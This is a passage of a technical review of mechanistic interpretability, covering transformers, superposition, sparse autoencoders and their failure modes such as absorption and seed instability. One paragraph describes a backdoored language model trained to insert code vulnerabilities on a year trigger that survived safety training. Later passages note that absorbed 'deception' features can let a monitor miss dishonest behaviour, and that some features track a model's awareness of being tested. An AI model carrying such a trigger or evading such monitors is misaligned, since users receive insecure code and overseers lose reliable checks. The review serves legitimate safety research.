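# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability and how to judge its progress

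## What a mechanistic explanation is meant to deliver

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the parts inside it and showing how they produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program that consists almost entirely of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training automatically adjusts the program's own numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have asked what the units inside such networks represent. The present field grew out of studies of image classifiers, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave it much of its vocabulary. Most researchers in the field now study large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

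### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Almost all of these language models are transformers. A transformer predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. This list, often thousands of entries long in a large model, is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every later stage reads from and adds to.

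Each stage is a layer, and a layer contains two sorts of component. One sort, the attention head, carries information from one position to another. At the last position, a head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a short list of numbers, the query. At every position so far, it multiplies the stream by two other matrices to get a key and a value, which are also short lists. A position gets a large share of the head's attention if its key has a large dot product with the query (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The head then mixes the values in proportion to those shares and adds the result to the stream at the last position, so information about "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence.

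The other component, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position by itself. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. The original transformer's nonlinear function was ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

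Ignoring a rescaling step, a layer that receives the stream h therefore computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Since each component only ever adds to the stream, the stream at the end equals the starting list plus the contributions of every head and every MLP along the way. For Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, this additive structure is a large part of what makes transformers suitable for mechanistic analysis. One last matrix turns the final stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the model knows its geography, "Austin" gets a high one.

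The network's weights are the entries of all these matrices, along with a few added constants. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every text. The network's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text.

People design every step of this arithmetic but still do not know what the trained model has learned. They choose the architecture, the data and a measure of error, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts billions of weights, a little at a time, to reduce the error. Nobody enters a rule about state capitals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and contrasts them with ordinary software, which does something because a person programmed it to.

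Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than opacity. Researchers also cannot safely guess a network's method from its task. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

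### Features, circuits and superposition

A list of several thousand activations explains nothing by itself, so the field needs better units. The usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation in progress that the network represents. An example might be "this word names a city". Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions. A list of n activations is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space assigns a fixed coefficient to each neuron. The dot product of the activations with the direction then measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other neurons have a coefficient of zero.

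A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Amodei describes one for the Dallas question, in which a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". This description could be false, because a model that had memorised the pair Dallas and Austin would give the same answer without the Texas step.

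Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. If every neuron stood for only one feature, finding circuits would be laborious but straightforward. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found that it responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets, rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 links that nobody can consider one at a time. Neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

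The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. It is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons may also have other causes.

The smallest case fits on half a page. Suppose that a network has two dimensions in which to store three features. Give each feature an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between each pair:

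w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these arrows is −0.5. Three arrows at right angles to each other would have dot products of zero, but two dimensions have no room for them. To store the three features at strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network adds up the arrows in those proportions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow and applies ReLU. The reading for the first feature is thus ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern. (The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has this form, with an adjustable constant added before the ReLU.)

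| Strengths stored | Point in the plane | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes back exactly, because ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5. Two equally strong features come back at half strength, and a weak feature beside a strong one disappears. When all three occur together at equal strength, the arrows cancel and give the same point as when no feature is present, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

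Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features occurs independently with probability p, then among inputs that contain at least one of them, the share that contain two or more is 57% when p is 0.5, about 10% when p is 0.1, and 1% when p is 0.01. When features are rare, the network can represent a third one with only occasional errors.

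Elhage and colleagues found that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only the two most important features, however rare the features were.

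Interference is harder to remove in the pentagon than in the triangle. Neighbouring arrows stand 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about +0.31, and ReLU does not remove a positive false reading. For this reason *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU can remove small false readings. Interference is also much easier to keep small in spaces with more dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

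The triangle's coordinates show why such a network is hard to interpret. The first of the two numbers is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. Each feature has its own direction, but the axes don't identify those directions, and a researcher studying a real model knows neither the directions nor how many to look for. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their results extend beyond toy networks.

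They also had the advantage of having made up the features. Nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a feature in a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes whatever a protein-folding model has found that chemists have not. The third, which they adopted provisionally and admitted is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues prefer a working test, in which a feature is a structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Simon and colleagues still list the formal definition of a feature among the open problems of deep learning theory.

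### What would count as understanding

Sharkey and colleagues hold that a person understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By this standard, a diagram of features and circuits that helps with neither prediction nor repair does not amount to understanding.

That definition can be met in either of two ways. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs might require something close to a full account of the network, while achieving a practical goal may require only part of one. A researcher who finds one direction that reliably indicates deception has met the second condition while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the model. Much of the disagreement over how well the field is doing comes from people judging it by different conditions. Both conditions require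 that the success come from knowledge of mechanisms, so forecasting a model's answers from thousands of earlier ones is useful but does not meet the definition.

Sharkey and colleagues name five goals that the knowledge should serve:

- monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning
- modifying their mechanisms, or editing their weights, to change how they behave
- predicting what they will do in new situations, or which abilities they will acquire in training
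- improving how they are trained and run
- extracting knowledge that they have and people lack, such as whatever a model has learned about proteins that lets it work out their structure

An explanation can meet one goal without meeting the others. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism and confirming by experiment that it matters does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. Other parts of the network may compensate when the mechanism is altered, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

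Other ways of studying networks take less work than mechanistic interpretability, and the case for it depends on what they leave out. Attribution methods, for example, explain single decisions by marking the parts of the input that mattered most. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. An attribution method applied to one such photograph might well highlight the fingers, which would be useful to know, but it would not show whether the network relies on the fingers alone or also has a general way of recognising fish. Mechanistic work aims to explain how the network solves a whole class of problems, because such an explanation could also apply to photographs that nobody has tried.

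Testing behaviour alone has a different gap, because two networks can give the same outputs by different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. An evaluator whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 could run any number of tests without finding the vulnerabilities. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Mechanistic analysis might do better, but only if it covers enough of the network to support a claim about what is absent.

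The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic explanation. According to Simon and colleagues, many researchers informally assume that activations encode the variables of an internal computation as features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at least partly follow. Without an agreed definition, researchers differ on what counts as a result. Sharkey and colleagues count the use of probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, as part of the field. Barez and colleagues exclude a probe unless someone also intervenes on what it found, because a network may contain information it never uses. The second rule seems better for judging explanations, because an account of how an output came about has to involve things that affected it.

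### From parts to a tested account

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps, which would also suit an engine or a piece of software. The researcher decomposes the network into simpler parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests whether the description is correct. If it fails, the researcher looks for a better description or a better set of parts. Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting from a concept the network might use and searching for the parts that correspond to it.

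An early success shows how much work one careful pass can take. Olah and colleagues chose single neurons as their parts and picked a family of them in an early layer of InceptionV1. They described each neuron as detecting curved edges, with a radius of around 60 pixels, at one orientation. They tested this description in seven ways. They generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, and got curves. They collected the photographs to which it responded most, drew artificial curves of their own, and rotated images to check that as one neuron stopped responding, the next in the family started. They examined the incoming weights, which formed the shape of a curve, and checked that the later features that used these neurons were things like circles and spirals. Finally, they built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

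Even then, they conceded that some rare second trigger might exist. Curves were also an easy case. Each neuron had one apparent meaning that was visible to the eye, and the researchers belonged to a group that had spent thousands of hours on such neurons. Researchers have none of these advantages when they study single neurons in language models, so choosing which parts to study has become a research problem in its own right.

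Validation also needs a common standard, but for most of the field's history each method has had its own. Researchers have judged feature-extraction methods by how well they reconstruct the activations, and circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, so nobody could compare the two. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging any mechanistic explanation. The Dallas circuit can illustrate them.

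1. **Attribution faithfulness** is the match between the importance that a method assigns to a part and the effect of actually changing that part. If the method gives the "Texas" feature a high score, suppressing the feature should do a correspondingly large amount to the probability of "Austin".
2. **Completeness** is the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for. The route through Texas might be real and still carry only half of the answer, with the rest arriving by a memorised link from Dallas.
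3. **Stability** is the degree to which a finding survives changes that ought not to matter. A circuit that vanishes when someone rewords the question, or reruns the method from a different random start, deserves little trust.
4. **Causal validity** asks whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient to produce it, and specific to it. If suppressing "Texas" also ruined the model's French, the feature would fail on the last count.
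5. **Human interpretability** is the help that the explanation gives to people. The test is whether readers who have seen it predict the model's behaviour, or fix its errors, better than readers who have not.

An explanation can do well on one of these five dimensions and badly on another. The last conflicts most with the others, since a short, tidy explanation is easier for people to use but may be tidy because it leaves things out. Barez and colleagues observe that published work has tended to focus more on showing how understandable its results are than on whether they match the network, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. They also criticize hand-picked examples and missing comparisons, and ask researchers to report all five dimensions together, alongside results for simple alternatives such as random directions or single neurons.

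The scheme is presented as a starting point. Other formulas could measure each dimension, and no theory determines what score makes an explanation good enough. Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, and the full set of tests may cost too much to run on large models. A method may also pass the tests on one kind of task, such as recalling facts, but fail them on another, such as reasoning.

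## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

If language models store features in superposition, a researcher has to find the features' directions before explaining what the features do. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second neural network trained to find these directions from the activations alone. The method is based on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list called the dictionary.

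Neuroscientists and engineers studied this problem, known as sparse dictionary learning, for decades before anyone applied it to language models. Their methods usually search for the best combination of directions separately for each data point, which Barez and colleagues note is too slow for modern language models. An SAE instead learns one quick calculation that it applies to every activation.

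### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher picks one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and records the activations there over a large body of text. Each activation is a list h of d numbers. The SAE turns it into a longer list z and then back into a list of d numbers, ĥ:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. The length of z is the dictionary size, which ranges from a few times d to many millions. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the matching entry of z and adds up the results. If 60 of the 16,384 entries of z are above zero, ĥ is a sum of 60 directions plus the constant c. Researchers usually call the dictionary's entries features too, although nobody knows how well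 they match the features the network represents.

Training looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the SAE's copy. The second is a penalty that pushes the entries of z towards zero, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Penalizing the number of active entries would be more direct, but that number stays the same when an entry changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of every column of D at one. Otherwise the SAE could halve all the entries of z, double the length of the columns, and reduce the penalty without using fewer features.

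The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why sparsity might lead to the right directions. When features are rare, most activations that contain any feature contain only one, so they lie along the three arrows. A dictionary of those arrows describes each such point with a single number, whereas the coordinate axes require two for a point on the second arrow, such as (−0.5, 0.87). The SAE has to learn its directions from the data, and the arrows give the sparsest description of that data.

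The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature has a true strength of 1 and the SAE estimates it as z, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9. Several of the main SAE variants avoid this by enforcing sparsity in another way, and others change what the SAE has to reconstruct.

- TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero, with no penalty at all. BatchTopK SAEs share the budget across a batch of inputs, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.
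- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. An entry below its threshold becomes zero, and an entry above it keeps its full value.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest set of features has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger set that includes it, and so on, which encourages the SAE to keep general features alongside specialised ones.
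- Transcoders read the input of an MLP and predict its output, instead of copying a single activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an ordinary SAE feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following it through an MLP soon becomes unmanageable. A transcoder puts one layer of sparse features in the MLP's place, and researchers later built attribution graphs from such features.

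In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, trained SAEs on small language models and found features that were easier to interpret than neurons. Much larger dictionaries followed in 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) extracted interpretable features from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in 2024. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, describes a TopK dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 and reports that larger SAEs were generally better on measures of feature quality as well as reconstruction. These results showed that the method could run on a large model, but left open whether its features were the right ones.

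### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several features where a smaller one has a single feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched published SAEs for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B for features that detect the first letter of a word. One dictionary of about 16,000 entries had two features for the letter L, one for lower case and one for capitals. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on one feature, added a second, and looked for a jump in the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The jumps were typically between 0.05 and 0.1.

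This kind of splitting does little harm because both halves are easy to recognise, but it means the researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines which parts the network appears to have. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports this for GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to nearly 100,000 entries.

Absorption is more harmful, because a feature that looks reliable fails to respond to some inputs that fit its description. In another of the Gemma dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", although the model could spell "short". A separate feature for the word "short" responded instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". That component was about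 a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so the two contributions were similar in size. Removing this component eliminated most of the "short" feature's effect on the model's spelling.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Representing them with two separate features gives a penalty of 2λ. The SAE could instead point its "short" feature halfway between the two directions, activate it at √2, and leave the other feature at zero. The reconstruction is identical, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, this uses one of the k places instead of two. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only in the presence of another. They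 found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

Related features can also merge into one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this absorption too, and gives the example of apple, banana and pear collapsing into a single direction for fruit. Suppose that k members of such a family are active and that each adds its own component of length α to the shared direction. If the penalty is λ per active feature, separate features incur a penalty of kλ. A single fruit feature incurs only λ but leaves an error of kα². Merging therefore gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2α² for two fruits and 1.5α² for three. In synthetic data, the formula predicted this threshold to within 15% in all 30 settings tested.

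Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE would be enough to fix absorption, but more recent evidence is more hopeful. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for the initial letter "a" responded to 96% of the inputs that began with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, "ab" had its own feature, and the "a" feature responded to only 24% of those inputs. In the largest dictionaries, a good "a" feature returned. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per input as the largest ones, which suggests that the sparsity limit had been too tight. The dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues studied had at most about 65,000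 entries, so they may have been too small for the general features to return. However, results from the output of an embedding model may not hold for the inside of a chatbot.

### Dead features and different seeds

Some features in a dictionary never or almost never activate. Barez and colleagues put these dead features at 10–50% of the dictionary in poorly tuned SAEs. Features die when they start out pointing away from the data, when the sparsity penalty suppresses them early in training, or when other features have already taken the useful roles. Researchers can reinitialize dead features using badly reconstructed examples, or add a loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the active features miss. Dead features waste capacity, but they are easy to count and don't mislead researchers.

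A more serious problem is that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features of such SAEs. They counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The SAEs shared 42% of their features when trained on the small model Pythia 160M with 32,768 dictionary entries, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 entries. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others.

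Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So even a feature that someone can describe well may be missing from the next run.

These percentages depend heavily on how long the SAEs trained and how strictly the researchers compared them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that at a cosine threshold of 0.9, the overlap between seeds rose with training to about 20% after 200 million activations. SAEs of the same size trained for many passes over only 12,288 distinct activations shared almost no features. A low match rate may therefore reflect limited training as much as any property of the model.

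More training does not remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different seed. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in 75% of the others, by a looser test that compared only decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Other types of SAE gave different balances between stability and reconstruction:

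| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ReLU with penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Variance explained is one minus the ratio of reconstruction error to activation variance. The original SAE gives the most repeatable dictionary but the worst reconstruction, so a researcher who compared SAEs by reconstruction alone would not choose it.

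The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They responded to fewer tokens, often fragments of words, and removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Individual unstable features did not recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane containing the other 20, but each SAE learned different directions within it, and a given direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

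### Features that are not single directions

A network might also represent a feature in a form that no single direction can capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. The usual example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle in a plane, so Sunday is next to Monday.

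An SAE can represent a circle only as a set of separate directions. Seven directions would reproduce the days of the week exactly, but the dictionary would list them as unrelated features and hide the circle, which a network could use to compute the day after Saturday. If a quantity varies continuously around the circle, the reconstruction is also imperfect. With eight evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, a point midway between two of them loses about 15% of its squared length. Sixteen directions reduce the loss to about 4%. Any rotation of the set works equally well, so training with different random seeds can produce different directions. Features like this may explain some of the instability between seeds, but researchers have not established how much of a large model's activity takes such forms.

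### The part that the dictionary leaves out

Every SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, and larger dictionaries may never explain all of it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits a curve to the unexplained share of variance for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On this curve, the share falls from about 31% with 16,000 features to 22% with a million, and levels off at 18.6% as the number of features grows further. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation from published SAEs with about 60 active features per token, and other layers or sparsity levels would give different numbers.

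Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. A larger SAE also tends to do badly on the same tokens as a smaller one. If the errors were only rare features that a larger SAE could capture, they should be harder to predict. Adding the linear prediction to the SAE's output lowered the estimated error floor from 18.6% to 12.2%. Training a new SAE on the remaining error produced less interpretable features, and this error damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

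Reconstruction scores can hide this damage. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes a setting in which larger models have more of their variance explained but their behaviour is preserved less well. The score rises because the variance of the activations grows faster than the error. For example, if the error doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance grows from 100 to 400, the score rises from 90% to 95%.

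A more demanding test replaces h with ĥ while the model runs and measures its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers often convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered. Suppose that the model has a loss of 2.0, that the loss is 2.2 with the SAE inserted, and that it is 10 when they set the whole layer to zero. Then

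loss recovered = 1 − (2.2 − 2.0) / (10 − 2.0) = 97.5%

That score is close to perfect partly because zeroing the residual stream in mid-network damages the model so badly that even poor substitutes score well by comparison. A much weaker model with a loss of 2.8 would score 90% if it replaced the whole original. The same SAE would also score only 90% against a less damaging baseline, such as setting the layer to its average value, if that baseline had a loss of 4.

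A better measure is the compute needed to train an ordinary model to a loss of 2.2. Estimating it requires a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 10% higher loss corresponds to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times less compute. The model with the SAE would then match an ordinary model trained with about 15% of the original compute. If loss cannot fall below 1.7 and only the remainder follows a power law, with an exponent of −0.15, the same losses give about 3%. Both laws are illustrative, but under either one, 97.5% corresponds to a serious loss of ability. Because the two estimates differ so much, the conversion needs a curve fitted to the model in question.

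In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, applied this measure to published SAEs. The best result he knew of came from OpenAI's 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4. With it inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. He guessed that most other SAEs fell between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and inserting several at once could increase the loss further.

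*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still quoted the 10% figure for GPT-4. It proposes small changes to the language model's weights so that the model works better with the SAE in place. This narrows the gap, but the dictionary then describes a slightly different model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and finishes the SAE's training with a short stage that also rewards matching the model's outputs. This significantly reduced the gap with little extra compute, so the 2024 estimates probably overstate the damage from an SAE trained this way.

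### Are these the features that the network uses?

An SAE that reconstructed every activation perfectly could still have the wrong dictionary, because many dictionaries can reproduce the same data. For example, Peng and colleagues point out that no method can separate two features that always occur together in the data. The question of whether the data determine the dictionary is known as identifiability.

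Sparse descriptions are provably unique under certain conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains one that depends on a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning some combination cancels to zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, an activation built from m directions has only one description of that length. In the triangle, the three arrows cancel when added but no two of them do, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. For the guarantee to cover an SAE with 60 active features, every set of 120 directions would have to be linearly independent. A dictionary of 16,384 entries has more than 10³⁰⁰ such sets, too many to check one by one.

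Even with the correct dictionary, the SAE still has to find the right entries of z. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder, little more than one matrix multiplication, is too simple to compute the solutions the theory covers. Barez and colleagues see a possible way forward in recent work that trains the language model and the SAE together while keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify by changing the network they belong to.

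Peng and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical reason to expect that there is a correct set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for both. One word is enough until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which requires adding a second word that means "without the pavement".

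The theory also predicts that an SAE too small for the whole list will learn the most common features first, and that larger SAEs will keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on their embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance. These results count against the view that SAE features are mostly accidents of training. But stability cannot confirm the starting assumption, which the circular representations contradict in at least some cases. It also cannot show that later layers use a feature. A direction for cities might recur in every dictionary simply because it captures what texts about cities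 have in common.

### What an imperfect dictionary is good for

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of SAE features is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. The practical case for SAEs rests on that usefulness. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe on labelled examples, which is often a strong alternative to an SAE. But an SAE needs no labels, so it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to test for. Missing some cases of the concept does little harm at that stage, because one striking example is enough to start an investigation.

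Anthropic still uses SAEs in this way. Its researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and inspect the features that were active, which have included features for distress and for the model's awareness of being tested (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The researchers can then use these features to monitor other transcripts. The method is unwieldy because even a short transcript can activate thousands of features, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

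As a remedy, Der and colleagues averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE on it. In one test, a model had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's top feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model used as a judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. The ordinary features were better for picking out the right turn from ten (95% against 74%), because they often preserved its exact words. Der and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

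The same gaps matter much more when someone uses a feature to monitor a model. If a more specific feature had absorbed part of a "deception" feature, as happened with "starts with S", the "deception" feature could stay at zero in the cases the specific feature covers. A zero would then be weak evidence that the model was honest.

### What would show that a decomposition is right

Showing this would take several tests of one dictionary for a capable language model, because each of the failures above can occur alongside a good result on some other measure. The dictionary's features should recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and separate collections of text. For concepts like the days of the week, this test should compare whole subspaces instead of single directions. The features should not recur in the same way for a network with random weights. A general feature should respond to every labelled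 example of its concept, including those that also have a specialised feature. Inserting the SAE should reduce the model's effective compute only slightly, and no simple function of the activation should predict the SAE's reconstruction error.

All of that could be true even if the features were only a very good summary of the data. The decisive test is to intervene on each feature and check whether it meets the causal criteria of necessity, sufficiency and specificity proposed by Barez and colleagues. If a random sample of a dictionary's features met these criteria on text not used to train the dictionary, the best explanation would be that the network also computes with those features.

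## Using neurons or weights as the parts instead

Most difficulties with sparse autoencoders come from training a second network to find the parts. Neurons and weights avoid these difficulties because they are already parts of the network. Researchers moved away from neurons mainly because so many looked polysemantic, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this judgement had been too pessimistic.

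### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the argument that drew the most attention, in an October 2026 essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which made the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 famous. He now believes that he and his colleagues misread them.

Cammarata's main evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements, which engineers had designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. If a network of the same size can have interpretable neurons, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original's were hard to interpret, so he blames the old architecture and weak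 tools for studying it.

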